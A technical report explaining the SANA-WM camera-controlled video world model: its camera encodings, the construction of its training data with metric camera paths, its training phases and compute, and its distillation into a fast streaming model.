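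For example, $D$ converts the world point (5, 0, 4) into (0, 0, 5), which is five metres straight ahead along the ray. $D$ has a fourth row and column because a 3-by-3 matrix can rotate a point but can't shift it. Each point therefore gets a fourth coordinate, which is always 1.

The original UCPE also included a map of which way is up. Zhang and colleagues needed it because they generated video from text alone, which leaves the camera's opening tilt undefined. SANA-WM uses only the ray component, and its starting picture usually shows which way is up.

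### How the rays enter attention

The UCPE branch runs alongside the main attention and computes its own queries, keys and values. It splits each vector into two parts. It divides the first part into groups of four numbers, treats each group like a point in space, and multiplies it by a matrix built from $D$. The second part uses RoPE, a standard method that rotates pairs of numbers by angles based on a token's position in the picture and in time. Zhang and colleagues give each part half of the vector. If SANA-WM does the same, each 112-number vector would have 14 groups of four.

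For the geometric part, the branch computes

$$\tilde q_i = D_i^\top q_i, \qquad \tilde k_j = D_j^{-1} k_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = D_j^{-1} v_j$$

The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ is then

$$\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j = q_i^\top\, D_i D_j^{-1}\, k_j$$

$D_j^{-1}$ first converts the coordinates of ray $j$ to world coordinates, and $D_i$ then converts those to the coordinates of ray $i$. Changing the world coordinate system would add a factor to every $D$ and its inverse to every $D^{-1}$. The two would cancel, so only the position of one ray relative to the other affects the match.

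This helps when the camera returns to an earlier viewpoint. If a token in second 50 has the same ray as one in second 5, then $D_i D_j^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, wherever the camera is in the world. The network can learn that tokens on the same ray should show the same thing, and apply this rule to any path without relearning it. It still needs to retain information from second 5, which depends on the GDN state and the softmax layers.

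The branch converts the values in a similar way. After attention combines them, the branch multiplies the result by $D_i$, so content from ray $j$ is expressed in the coordinates of ray $i$. *DPPE* (2026), a later paper on camera encodings, treats this as fundamentally different from encoding the queries and keys, which mainly biases how similar two tokens appear.

Zhang and colleagues added UCPE to a model with softmax attention, where the world coordinates cancel exactly. SANA-WM's branch uses GDN, where they cancel only partly. GDN's delta rule also compares keys with one another to determine what the state already holds, and both keys carry a factor of $D^{-1}$. Rotating the world's axes leaves this comparison unchanged, but moving the origin changes it. The practical effect is probably small if every path has a consistent origin, such as the position of the first camera.

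The UCPE branch shares its gates with the main branch, so at each frame both fade old content at the same rate and correct errors to the same degree.

A final projection, a matrix of trainable weights, feeds the UCPE branch's output into the main attention's output. Its weights all start at zero, so at the first training step the network behaves exactly as it did before the branch was added, and random camera signals can't disrupt what it has learned about video. The projection can still learn because its first update depends on the branch's output, which is not zero. Once its weights have changed, the rest of the branch starts to learn too.

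Zhang and colleagues also used a parallel branch with a projection that starts at zero. Inserting the branch after the main attention, rather than in parallel, raised the rotation error from 4.12 to 4.68 degrees, while inserting it before made little difference (4.03 degrees).

### Eight poses in 48 channels

The fine branch describes each ray by its Plücker coordinates, which are the ray's direction $d$ and its moment $o \times d$. The moment is the cross product of the camera's position and the direction. For the ray in the example,

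$$o \times d = (2, 0, 0) \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0, -1.6, 0)$$

so its six coordinates are (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, −1.6, 0). The length of the moment, 1.6, is the distance in metres from the world's origin to the line on which the ray lies.

A useful property of the moment is that it doesn't depend on which point along the ray one uses. Starting from (5, 0, 4), five metres further along, gives

$$(5, 0, 4) \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0,\; 4 \times 0.6 - 5 \times 0.8,\; 0) = (0, -1.6, 0)$$

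The six numbers therefore describe the whole line of sight, so the central ray of a camera moving straight ahead keeps the same coordinates. Only the coordinates of the rays around it change, which is why the branch needs a map of rays across the whole picture.

Each ordinary frame has a ray map with six numbers per pixel. Zhu and colleagues stack the eight maps that belong to one latent frame, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 channels. During a turn at 1.2 degrees per frame, the sideways component of the central ray might be 0, 0.021, 0.042 and so on up to 0.146. These eight values distinguish a steady turn from a sudden one, which UCPE can't do because it has only one ray per token.

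A small network layer, the patch embedder, converts the 48 channels into one vector per token. Each of the 20 transformer blocks has its own projection, which adds this vector to the video tokens immediately after self-attention. Zhu and colleagues say that both the embedder and the projections start at zero. If every weight in both were exactly zero, neither could learn, because each would multiply the other's training signal by zero, so the code presumably differs from this description.

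The main weakness of Plücker coordinates is that they depend on the choice of origin. Moving the origin changes the moments even if the scene and the camera's movement stay the same. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding*, measured the effect by training small transformers to render a scene from a new viewpoint. On footage of houses, the rendered images had a PSNR of 20.48 decibels with Plücker maps as input and reached 22.80 with an encoding based on relative camera positions. With about 100 times the training compute for both versions, the gap shrank from 2.3 to 0.9 decibels, so a transformer can partly learn to compensate.

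Li and colleagues also found that the two kinds of input work well together. In one test, a model had to find the picture with the wrong camera pose in a set of nine. It succeeded 76.9% of the time with Plücker maps alone and 90.5% with the relative encoding added. Replacing the Plücker maps with plain ray directions, measured from each camera, raised the figure to 93.0%. The same replacement would not work in SANA-WM's fine branch, which is meant to convey camera movement, because those directions stay the same however the camera moves. Plücker maps measured from the first of each group of eight poses might avoid the problem, but Zhu and colleagues did not include them in their comparison.

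### The alternative encoding, and a comparison of five settings

The relative encoding that Li and colleagues proposed is called PRoPE, for Projective Positional Encoding. It changes queries, keys and values in the same way as UCPE, but uses one matrix for the whole camera instead of one for each ray:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} K & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} T$$

Here $T$ converts world coordinates into the camera's coordinates, and $K$ is the 3-by-3 matrix of intrinsics. Attention between tokens from cameras $i$ and $j$ depends on $P_i P_j^{-1}$, in which the world coordinates cancel as before. For two tokens in the same picture, this product is the identity matrix, so only RoPE distinguishes their positions.

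Including the intrinsics makes a large difference when the zoom varies. In another version of the drawing test, Li and colleagues zoomed each picture by a random factor of up to three. An older relative encoding that used only the pose fell to 15.77 decibels, while PRoPE reached 21.42.

PRoPE can't describe a lens that bends straight lines, such as a fisheye, because it uses a single matrix. UCPE handles these lenses by calculating each ray separately. On clips with varied lenses, Zhang and colleagues measured a rotation error of 4.12 degrees for UCPE and 5.35 for PRoPE. This advantage matters less for SANA-WM, whose intrinsics describe an ordinary lens without distortion.

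Zhu and colleagues compared the encodings in SANA-WM's architecture. They fine-tuned a model for 10,000 steps in each of five settings, then generated five-second clips to match held-out videos from OmniWorld, a collection of synthetic and game footage. None of these test models was among the three released versions.

To measure camera control, the SANA-WM team recovered the camera's path from each generated clip with a reconstruction network, Pi3X, and aligned it with the requested path. Translation error is the average distance between the two paths, and the combined error compares the full pose matrices. The alignment also rescales the recovered path, so these figures don't show whether the camera travelled the right distance in metres. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how closely a set of generated videos resembles real ones. Lower is better in every column.

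| Camera input | Rotation error (degrees) | Translation error | Combined error | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 16.93 | 0.2347 | 0.4937 | 348.93 |
| Plücker only | 16.02 | 0.2340 | 0.4742 | 339.45 |
| PRoPE | 6.29 | 0.1857 | 0.2629 | 326.70 |
| UCPE only | 7.73 | 0.1350 | 0.2453 | **314.88** |
| UCPE and Plücker | **6.21** | **0.1162** | **0.2047** | 320.80 |

The model with no camera control had to guess the movement from the picture and the text, and its rotation error of 17 degrees serves as the baseline. Plücker maps alone barely improved on that baseline, while either relative encoding cut the rotation error by more than half.

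Adding Plücker maps to UCPE reduced the rotation error by 20% and the translation error by 14%. One would expect this if UCPE conveys the overall path and the Plücker maps fill in the movement within each latent frame, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Zhu and colleagues describe the Plücker-only setting as "input-level", whereas the fine branch adds its signal in every block, so the Plücker-only and combined settings may differ in more than whether they use UCPE.

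The poor result for Plücker maps alone is also only weak evidence against them in general. Ten thousand training steps may be too few to learn from coordinates that depend on the origin, and the result may depend on where the signal enters the network. The LingBot-World models use Plücker maps to adjust the transformer's internal features, while TencentARC's *SCoPE*, another camera-controlled video model, puts Plücker rays directly into the queries and keys.

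The case for UCPE over PRoPE is based on how accurately the video follows the camera's position. UCPE combined with Plücker maps had a 37% lower translation error than PRoPE alone. Their rotation errors were nearly equal (6.21 and 6.29 degrees), and PRoPE alone had a lower rotation error than UCPE alone. Zhu and colleagues did not test PRoPE with Plücker maps, so a version of SANA-WM built on PRoPE might have been about as accurate. SGLang's guide labels the model's camera control "UCPE + PRoPE", but the paper uses PRoPE only as an alternative in this comparison.

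UCPE alone had the best FVD, about 2% lower than the combination. With only one result per setting, a difference that small could easily be noise. Even if it is real, the combination's better control looks worth a slightly higher FVD for a model meant to follow a path. *CRePE* (2026) improved on most of UCPE's scores by sampling several distances along each ray, although UCPE again had a slightly better FVD, at 463.5 against 465.3.

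The comparison is good evidence that the camera branches work over five seconds, but small errors in direction or position can add up over a minute, so minute-long videos need a separate test.

### What a camera path can't express

Both branches receive only camera poses and intrinsics, so a user can use them to move the camera up to a closed door but not to open it. The user can describe the door opening in the text prompt, but the prompt covers the whole clip, so it can't reliably control when the door opens.

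A camera path can still affect more than the viewpoint if the training data link camera movement to other things in the scene. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from UCPE's, uses the same encoding in a model that also generates sound. In scenes that show a character from behind, moving the camera forward makes the character walk, because game footage usually shows the two together. *EchoWM* claims control only over navigation and viewpoint, not free control over what characters do.

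In a game, pressing the forward key moves the player only if nothing is in the way. The EchoWM team recorded both the key presses and the camera's actual movement in games, and trained on the movement. SANA-WM also takes the camera's path as given, so it never has to predict whether a move would succeed. If the requested path runs through a wall, a game engine would stop the camera, but SANA-WM has to generate a view from inside the wall or beyond it. This hardly matters for filmmaking, but someone testing a robot's decisions needs a simulator largely to predict the result of each movement, which SANA-WM instead takes as input.

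## Preparing video with known camera positions

SANA-WM needs videos paired with their camera paths, measured in metres, to learn how camera movement changes the picture. If the units differed between clips, an input of "1 forward" might mean one metre in one clip and five in another, and a user who asked for one metre could get anything in between.

Zhang and colleagues rejected rescaling every camera path to the same length for EchoWM because it would make a walk and a drive look alike, and because it can change the camera's speed where one stretch of video continues another.

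Web video has no record of the camera's path. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Sekai2* that datasets with camera paths are mostly short or made for 3D reconstruction. Software can estimate a path from the footage, but Rockwell (2025), in *Dynamic Camera Poses and Where to Find Them*, warns that most internet videos are unsuitable. Some are cartoons, some are heavily edited, and others lack a clear frame of reference. *OmniWorld* (2025) adds that transitions, surfaces with little texture and abrupt movements make traditional methods fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore started from public datasets that other researchers had selected, and built a procedure to give every dataset camera paths in metres.

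### Recovering the path from the footage

The procedure builds on ViPE, an open tool from NVIDIA that works as follows, according to Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ViPE*:

1. Segmentation networks mark people, cars and other things that can move, so that the calculation relies on the static background.
2. ViPE selects keyframes, adding a new one whenever the picture has shifted far enough since the last.
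3. Another network estimates how far each part of the picture moved between keyframes, and a tracker follows sharp corners at full resolution.
4. A solver adjusts the camera poses, the intrinsics and the distances to the scene until together they explain the observed movement. This is called bundle adjustment.
5. ViPE works out the pose of each remaining frame from the two nearest keyframes.

For example, suppose the focal length is 640 pixels and the solver currently estimates that the camera moved 0.2 metres sideways past a post 4 metres away. The post should shift by 640 × 0.2 / 4 = 32 pixels. If it shifts by 40 pixels instead, the solver can match the shift exactly by either lengthening the movement to 0.25 metres or bringing the post closer, to 3.2 metres. Other objects in view help choose between such solutions, but they can't determine the overall scale, because doubling every distance,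 including the camera's movement, leaves the picture unchanged. ViPE therefore also uses a network that estimates depth in metres from a single picture, and penalizes solutions that differ from those estimates.

Huang and colleagues measured an average position error of 3.6 centimetres on indoor test videos of a static scene and 9.2 metres on driving videos of up to 1,024 frames. The driving error was less than half that of any rival they tested. They describe the resulting depth maps as "near-metric".

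Zhu and colleagues found ViPE's depth estimates unstable on long videos. If its depth network estimates that the same wall is 4 metres away at one moment and 5 metres away at another, the recovered camera path is stretched too. They replaced that network with Pi3X and MoGe-2. Pi3X processes many frames together, which keeps the scene's shape consistent over a long clip but leaves its overall scale uncertain. MoGe-2 processes one frame at a time and estimates distances in metres.

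Published tests give some support for this choice. *π³* (2025), the paper behind Pi3X's model family, reports a path error of 0.074 on computer-animated scenes, compared with 0.167 for the earlier model VGGT. On indoor videos with moving subjects, the two were about equal, at 0.014 and 0.012. *MoGe-2* (2025) includes example scenes in which its model's estimates match known measurements better than those of rival models. However, MoGe-2 estimates size from a single picture, so it could presumably mistake a realistic doll's house for a full-size one.

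### Fitting and smoothing the scale

To combine the two, NVIDIA's software finds a scale factor $s$ for each frame that brings the Pi3X depths $p_i$ as close as possible to the MoGe-2 depths $m_i$:

$$\min_s \sum_i w_i\,(s\,p_i - m_i)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is one divided by the depth, so nearby points count for more. Take three points with Pi3X depths of 1, 2 and 5 units and MoGe-2 depths of 2, 4 and 13 metres. The two near points suggest a factor of 2 and the far one suggests 2.6. Without weights, the far point dominates:

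$$s = \frac{2 + 8 + 65}{1 + 4 + 25} = 2.5$$

With the Pi3X depth in the weights, the formula reduces to the sum of the MoGe-2 depths divided by the sum of the Pi3X depths:

$$s = \frac{2 + 4 + 13}{1 + 2 + 5} = 2.375$$

Zhu and colleagues do not specify which model's depths set the weights, but the choice makes little difference here, since MoGe-2's depths would give 2.34. After scaling, ViPE receives depths in metres with Pi3X's consistent shape.

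The software then smooths the factor over time. Each new value is 99% of the previous smoothed value plus 1% of the current frame's estimate. If a MoGe-2 error raises one frame's estimate by 1, to 3.375, the smoothed factor rises by only 0.01. However, errors at the start fade slowly. If the average begins with the first frame's estimate, that estimate still has a weight of 20% after another 160 frames, or ten seconds at 16 frames a second.

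### Solving for the lens in every frame

For ordinary lenses, the original ViPE assumed one focal length for the whole video and an optical centre in the middle of the picture. Web videos often break these assumptions through zooming, cropping or digital stabilization. With the focal length fixed, the solver has to treat a zoom as camera movement. For example, doubling the focal length enlarges a flat wall 4 metres away exactly as much as walking 2 metres towards it. A model trained on the resulting camera paths would learn the wrong relationship between camera movement and what appears in the video.

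Zhu and colleagues let each frame have its own two focal lengths and image centre, so a one-minute clip has 3,844 lens values to solve instead of one. This extra freedom also allows the opposite mistake, in which the solver treats real movement as a zoom, especially when the scene is flat and has few depth cues.

Zhu and colleagues report no test of the modified ViPE on videos with known camera paths, so it is hard to say how accurate the training paths are. A model trained on them follows requested paths well, which is indirect evidence of their accuracy, but the measurement of how well it does so also relies on Pi3X. Other teams have adopted the approach. EchoWM replaces Pi3X with a different network and reconstructs windows of about a minute before cutting them into shorter clips, so that neighbouring clips share one coordinate system.

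### Sources that supply depth or camera paths

Some datasets already include some of the data that otherwise has to be estimated. OmniWorld provides depth for each frame, so ViPE uses that instead of the estimated depth, and MoGe-2 only converts the result to metres.

Other sources supply the camera path. For the game footage in *Sekai*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a photography game with realistic landscapes while a script read the camera's pose from the game engine. *DL3DV-10K* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides 10,510 high-resolution videos of real places, along with camera paths.

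For these sources, Zhu and colleagues keep the supplied path and use Pi3X to find its scale. Pi3X reconstructs the scene and its own camera path, and the software looks for the rotation, shift and change of size that best align the two paths. *SolarWM* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the method for a larger dataset, describes how the method limits the influence of bad frames. The software aligns the paths once, drops the 20% of frames that match worst, and aligns them again.

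The SolarWM team describes Pi3X's structure as ambiguous in scale. If so, this fit alone can't convert a path from arbitrary units to metres, and each DL3DV scene may be too large or too small by a constant factor. The shape of the path and the camera's rotations would still be right.

### What the training set contains

The largest source is a high-quality selection from *SpatialVID* (2025). That dataset already had camera paths from a tool called MegaSaM, but NVIDIA recalculated them because, as the ViPE team points out, MegaSaM's paths have no definite scale. The other real footage comes from DL3DV, Sekai's YouTube walking tours, and MiraData, a collection of longer videos. The hours in the table are calculated from the clip counts and lengths.

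| Source | Footage | Clip length | Clips | Hours (calculated) | Basis of the camera path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVID-HQ | Real | 10 s | 158,369 | 440 | ViPE with Pi3X and MoGe-2 |
| DL3DV | Real | 10 s | 5,691 | 16 | Supplied path and Pi3X |
| DL3DV, rendered | Synthetic | 60 s | 14,881 | 248 | Supplied path and Pi3X |
| OmniWorld | Synthetic | 60 s | 1,720 | 29 | ViPE with supplied depth |
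| Sekai-Game | Synthetic | 60 s | 3,560 | 59 | Supplied path and Pi3X |
| Sekai Walking-HQ | Real | 60 s | 9,767 | 163 | ViPE with Pi3X and MoGe-2 |
| MiraData | Real | 60 s | 18,987 | 316 | ViPE with Pi3X and MoGe-2 |
| **Total** | | | **212,975** | **1,271** | |

Only 48,915 of the 213,000 clips (23%) last a full minute. They make up 815 of the 1,271 hours of video, and ten-second clips make up the other 456. About 41% of the one-minute clips are synthetic.

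The amount of distinct footage may be smaller. NVIDIA released part of the data for non-commercial research as Efficient-Large-Model's *SANA-WM Example Training Dataset*. It contains 1,618 Sekai-Game clips in a folder whose name includes "ovl640", which probably means that neighbouring clips share 640 of their 961 frames. If so, most of these clips add only about 20 seconds of new video each.

It is also unclear how much a model needs to train on minute-long clips. SolarWM reports that four models trained only on five-second sequences can keep generating for minutes to hours, which is evidence that long videos don't require long training clips. But continuing a video is easier than showing the same room again after 40 seconds, and a five-second clip can't contain an example of such a return.

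### Turning 3D scans into one-minute clips

DL3DV's scenes are static and its videos were not made as one-minute clips, but they show each place from enough angles to build a 3D copy and render new video of it along any camera path. Zhu and colleagues took this idea from HY-WorldPlay, another open world model.

The 3D copy is a Gaussian splat reconstruction, which represents a scene as a large cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Software can draw the blobs from any viewpoint, but the picture breaks down where the original camera saw little. The team therefore generates and checks paths in several steps:

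1. It creates 40 candidate paths per scene. Ten stay close to the original camera positions, and 30 use other movements, such as orbits, spirals, crane shots and random walks.
2. It scales each path to the scene, keeps it inside the area that the original camera covered, and smooths it.
3. Before rendering the full clip, it tests every tenth frame. At least 70% of the tested frames must have enough blobs in view. A second test divides the picture into 32 by 32 tiles and rejects views with more than 65% of the tiles empty.
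4. After rendering, it discards clips in which more than 30% of the frames are nearly blank.
5. A diffusion model called DiFix3D repairs each frame in a single step, with the instruction "remove degradation".

The test allows up to 65% of tiles to be empty, but it counts only a sample of the blobs' centres. A large blob can cover many tiles with its centre in one of them, so the rendered picture usually has fewer empty tiles than the test counts. The selection as a whole is strict. If the team used all 10,510 scenes, the 14,881 finished clips are about one in 28 of the candidates.

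These clips have two advantages over web video. The software places the camera, so the path matches the rendered scene exactly, apart from any error in overall scale. Paths such as orbits can also return the camera to places it has already shown, which He and colleagues say is uncommon in ordinary web video. For *Sekai2*, they recorded 1,283 panoramic videos along routes chosen for loops and repeat visits.

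The main drawback is that nothing in the rendered scenes moves. DiFix3D also repairs every frame separately, so it could add detail that flickers between frames.

### Removing bad clips

Zhu and colleagues filter the clips for picture quality, colour saturation, scene cuts, and too little or too much motion. They also use a vision-language model to count people, vehicles and animals, because the camera path can't explain their movement. The limit is 10 for most of the sources that have one, and 25 for the walking tours. The SolarWM team went further and used a video model to erase people and vehicles, producing 543,000 cleaned clips.

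Three more filters look for errors in the camera data:

- **Field of view.** Both the horizontal and the vertical field of view must lie between 25 and 120 degrees. This removes extreme lenses and failed lens estimates. For a 1280-by-704 clip with square pixels, the vertical limit is the stricter one for long lenses and rules out any horizontal field of view below about 44 degrees.
- **Focal mismatch.** The horizontal and vertical focal lengths may differ by at most 20% of their average. They are nearly equal in most video, so a large gap suggests that the solver has distorted the lens to explain something else. Focal lengths of 1,000 and 800 pixels differ by 22% and fail.
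- **Scale variation.** The standard deviation of the per-frame scale factors, divided by their mean, may not exceed 2. This removes clips in which the estimated size of the scene fluctuates wildly.

The last limit is very permissive. If the scale factor doubles halfway through a clip, the variation is only 0.33. Even with a hundredfold jump, the variation would stay below 1 and the clip would pass. The filter catches brief, extreme spikes, but the clip's metric consistency depends mostly on the earlier fitting and smoothing.

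SolarWM applies similar filters to many of the same sources, so its results give an idea of how much these filters remove. It kept 95% of its ten-second DL3DV clips but only 15% of those from MiraData. Long web videos with usable camera data are therefore much scarcer than the size of the original collections suggests.

### Captions without camera directions

Each clip also needs a text description. Zhu and colleagues use captions that describe the objects, layout and appearance of a scene but leave out phrases such as "pan left" or "move forward". They call these scene-static captions and took the practice from LingBot-World.

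If captions described the camera's movement, the model could learn to follow them instead of the camera path. Suppose every clip in which the camera turns left has a caption that mentions the turn. The model has already been trained to use text, while its camera branches start with no influence. Following the caption would therefore be the easier way to reduce its error, and the camera branches would learn less. The model might then turn left when the text mentioned it but respond weakly to a path that specified 48 degrees. Removing the movement from the captions leaves the path as the only input that describes it.

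Zhu and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of caption, so the size of the effect in SANA-WM is unknown. Other teams take the same precaution. Zhang and colleagues remove descriptions of events and camera movement when they train EchoWM's camera control, and SolarWM's captioning instructions forbid any mention of camera motion. *Sekai2* provides both versions, with camera descriptions marked so that developers can remove them.

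Users of SANA-WM should write prompts in the style of the training captions, describing the place and using the camera path to specify the movement.

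## Training the model and making it fast

Training on minute-long clips takes a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues used them only in the last two of five phases. They changed the VAE and the attention first, on short clips, where each step takes less compute and failures are easier to diagnose. The GPU-hours in the table are calculated from the number of days.

| Phase | Training clips | Steps | Clips per step | Days on 64 H100s | GPU-hours |
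|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the new VAE | SANA-Video's fine-tuning data | 50,000 | Not given | 3.5 | 5,400 |
| Switching to GDN | The same data, 5 s | 30,000 | 64 | 2.75 | 4,200 |
| Adding softmax layers | The same data, 5 s | 30,000 | 64 | 2 | 3,100 |
| Minute-long video and camera control | SANA-WM's training set, 60 s | 31,000 | 32 | 8 | 12,300 |
| Fine-tuning on selected clips | About 50,000 clips, 60 s | 10,000 | 32 | 2.5 | 3,800 |

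This report names the phases because the paper numbers its stages in two different ways. In the main text, "stage 4" means the causal fine-tuning and distillation that follow all five phases, but in the training schedule it means the fine-tuning on selected clips. "Stage 1" can mean adapting to the VAE, switching to GDN, or the base generator as opposed to the refiner.

The new VAE's latents have a different number of channels, so SANA-Video's network could not take them as input or produce them as output. Zhu and colleagues replaced the network's input and output layers with untrained ones, kept the other weights, and trained the whole network for 50,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had needed only 5,000 to 10,000 steps to adapt the SANA image generator to new video VAEs, possibly because their network only had to relearn images at that stage.

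The last phase may have been less selective than its name suggests. It used about 50,000 one-minute clips, but the whole training set described earlier contains only 48,915. Either nearly all of those clips qualified, or some came from elsewhere. It is also unclear how the ten-second clips were used in the previous phase, since the schedule lists a clip length of one minute. If that phase used only one-minute clips, the model trained on each about 20 times.

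Training on long clips took less GPU time than their length suggests. Each minute-long clip took about 45 GPU-seconds, compared with 6 for each five-second clip in the phase that added softmax layers, which is nearly eight times as much time for 11 times as many tokens. Compressing the long clips in advance saved some time because the VAE did not have to run during training. The team also wrote GPU programs that combine several operations into one, which reduced memory traffic and made the work 1.5 to 2 times as efficient.

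### What the 15 days leave out

The headline training time of 15 days on 64 H100s is 15 × 24 × 64 = 23,040 GPU-hours. This covers the last four phases in the table, which add up to 15.25 days. It excludes the adaptation to the new VAE and the training of SANA-Video, which Chen and colleagues say took 12 days on 64 H100s. Including both brings the total to about 47,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the headline figure. Some of SANA-Video's 12 days may have gone into versions that SANA-WM doesn't build on, but the total also leaves out the training of the original SANA image generator.

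This is still cheap for a video model. Chen and colleagues put the cost of training SANA-Video at as little as 1% of the cost of training MovieGen, Meta's video generator. By the same measure, 47,000 GPU-hours is less than 3% of MovieGen's training cost.

A bigger omission is that Zhu and colleagues give no separate budget for the training that came after the bidirectional model, which included causal fine-tuning, distillation and the refiner. Yet the 4.5-degree rotation error, the 36-fold throughput and the 34-second time all come from versions that needed some of this extra training. NVIDIA's documentation describes the 15 days as "pre-training", which is more accurate than the paper's statement that training was completed in that time.

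### Splitting a clip between two GPUs

Training needs much more memory than generation because the GPU has to keep intermediate results from every layer until it has calculated how to adjust the weights. In the two long-video phases, NVIDIA therefore split each clip in half across two GPUs. This is easy for operations that treat every frame separately, but a GDN layer processes frames in order. The second GPU needs the state from the end of the first half, and would be idle while it waited.

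The solution uses the property described earlier, that any run of GDN updates reduces to two matrices:

$$S_{\text{end}} = S_{\text{start}}\,C + H$$

Here $C$ is the product of the run's transition matrices, and $H$ is the state the run would produce if it started from zero. Each GPU can calculate both for its own half without knowing the starting state.

To see this with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose a clip has four latent frames and each GPU takes two:

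1. On the first GPU, the updates are "multiply by 0.9 and add 2", then "multiply by 0.8 and add 1". The product is $C_1 = 0.72$. Starting from zero, the state becomes 2 and then 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, so $H_1 = 2.6$.
2. At the same time, the second GPU works through "multiply by 0.5 and add 3", then "multiply by 0.9 and add 1". This gives $C_2 = 0.45$ and $H_2 = 3.7$.
3. The GPUs exchange these results. The clip starts with an empty state, so the second half must start from $H_1$, or 2.6.
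4. The second GPU can now calculate the correct output for each of its frames. Its final state is 2.6 × 0.45 + 3.7 = 4.87.

Processing all four frames in order also gives 2, 2.6, 4.3 and 4.87. With a third GPU, the third part would start from $H_1C_2 + H_2$, and so on. The backward pass of the bidirectional model can use the same method, starting from the end of the clip.

Because the method is exact, the GDN layers can learn to use information from the first half of the clip in the second half, such as how a room looked at 5 seconds when the camera returns to it at 50 seconds. They could not learn this if each GPU started from an empty state.

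The exchange is also small. For one layer's main attention, $C$ and $H$ together hold about 500,000 numbers, while the keys and values for half a minute of video hold about 240 million. The softmax layers need a larger exchange because they compare tokens directly, but Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they split those layers. For the convolutions over time, the GPUs copy only a few frames across the boundary.

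### Learning to generate without the future

The five phases produce the bidirectional model. Zhu and colleagues then made the full-step causal model by continuing to train the same weights while hiding all future chunks. The GDN layers' backward pass restarts at every chunk boundary, and the convolutions can't use frames from the next chunk. In SANA-Video, Chen and colleagues stored the last frame of the previous chunk for the convolution and replaced the first frame of the next chunk with zeros.

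The network can already generate scenes and follow a camera. It still has to be trained to generate each chunk before the later ones exist. If the camera is approaching a corner, the bidirectional model can adjust the wall to fit the room that later appears around the corner, whereas the causal model has to finish the wall first and then generate a room that fits it.

The two models differ enough that *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of how stable world models remain over long runs, evaluates them separately. The causal version it evaluates generates 24 frames per chunk, which matches the three latent frames in SGLang's default setting.

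Generating video in chunks makes the model responsive but not fast. At the throughput Zhu and colleagues report, the full-step causal model takes about 20 minutes to generate a one-minute clip on one H100, and the bidirectional model takes 16 minutes. With three latent frames per chunk, someone steering the camera would wait about 30 seconds for each 1.5 seconds of video.

### Training on the model's own output

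A causal model can learn to generate each chunk from real footage of the chunks before it, but at run time it has only its own earlier chunks. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model makes each chunk 1% brighter than the last. If every training example starts from real footage, the training error reflects only a single 1% increase. Over 40 chunks at run time, the brightness grows by a factor of $1.01^{40}$, or about 1.49, and the model was never trained to continue from such a bright picture.

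*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li et al.) addresses the mismatch between training and use by running the model during training as it would run for a user. The model generates a chunk, stores its keys and values, and continues from that chunk instead of from real footage. The training procedure then scores the generated video and adjusts the weights. Because the model continues from its own output, any drift in brightness affects the score.

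Generated video is difficult to score because it has no single correct answer to match. A generated corridor may have a door where the real one had a window, and both can be good. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) avoids this problem by comparing the student's videos as a group with those of a slower teacher. SGLang's guide describes the released streaming weights as a "DMD self-forcing checkpoint".

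It uses two diffusion models, the teacher and a critic that trains continuously on the student's videos. The procedure adds noise to a student video, and both models estimate the clean version. The teacher's estimate leans towards videos the teacher would make, while the critic's leans towards videos the student makes. The difference between the estimates shows which way to change the student's output, and no change is needed once they agree. For example, if the teacher estimates a brightness of 2.2 and the critic 2.9, the student should make the picture darker.

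This also allows fewer steps. Ordinary diffusion models first predict blurry averages, which don't look like the teacher's finished videos, so DMD pushes the student towards a single sharp result. But the student can meet this objective while producing a narrower range of videos than the teacher could.

LongSANA also used self-forcing, but it started from a five-second model, while SANA-WM already has models trained on minute-long clips that could serve as teachers. But Zhu and colleagues don't say which model was the teacher or how long the student's training videos were. If those videos were only a few seconds long, the student would lose much of the advantage of a teacher trained on full minutes.

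Self-forcing is also no longer the newest method. *Causal Forcing & Causal Forcing++*, from a team that includes researchers at Tsinghua University, changes how the student is initialized before DMD. It reports significantly better picture quality and motion than Self Forcing at the same training budget and speed. The comparison doesn't include SANA-WM, so any gain for this model is unknown.

### From 60 steps to four

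The distilled streaming model turns pure noise into a finished chunk of video in four steps. SGLang's guide lists the noise levels at which the steps start as 1000, 960, 889 and 727 out of 1000. The first three steps together remove about a quarter of the noise, and the last removes the rest.

The levels look arbitrary but match a simple formula. Starting with the evenly spaced values $t = 1$, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, it gives

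$$\sigma = \frac{8t}{1+7t} = 1,\; 0.960,\; 0.889,\; 0.727$$

This concentrates the steps at high noise levels, where the model settles the broad layout of the chunk.

Distillation also removes a less visible cost. For good results, NVIDIA's default settings for the bidirectional model use guidance, which runs the network twice at every step, once with the text prompt and once without. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

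$$v = v_{\text{no text}} + g\,(v_{\text{text}} - v_{\text{no text}})$$

With NVIDIA's default of $g = 5$, predictions of 2 without the text and 3 with it combine to give 2 + 5 × (3 − 2) = 7. The distilled model runs without guidance, so each step needs only one pass through the network. If the full-step causal model uses guidance in the same way, distillation cuts the work from 120 passes per chunk to four.

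### A fixed window for exact attention

The streaming version's softmax layers also attend only to a window of recent latent frames and the first latent frame, which serves as an attention sink.

The sink is useful because softmax weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the window matches a query well. In that case, transformers often learn to put the weight on the earliest tokens. Dropping those tokens would shift the weight to frames that match poorly and could destabilize the output. In SANA-WM, the first latent frame also holds the user's starting picture, so keeping it gives every chunk a clean reference for the scene's appearance.

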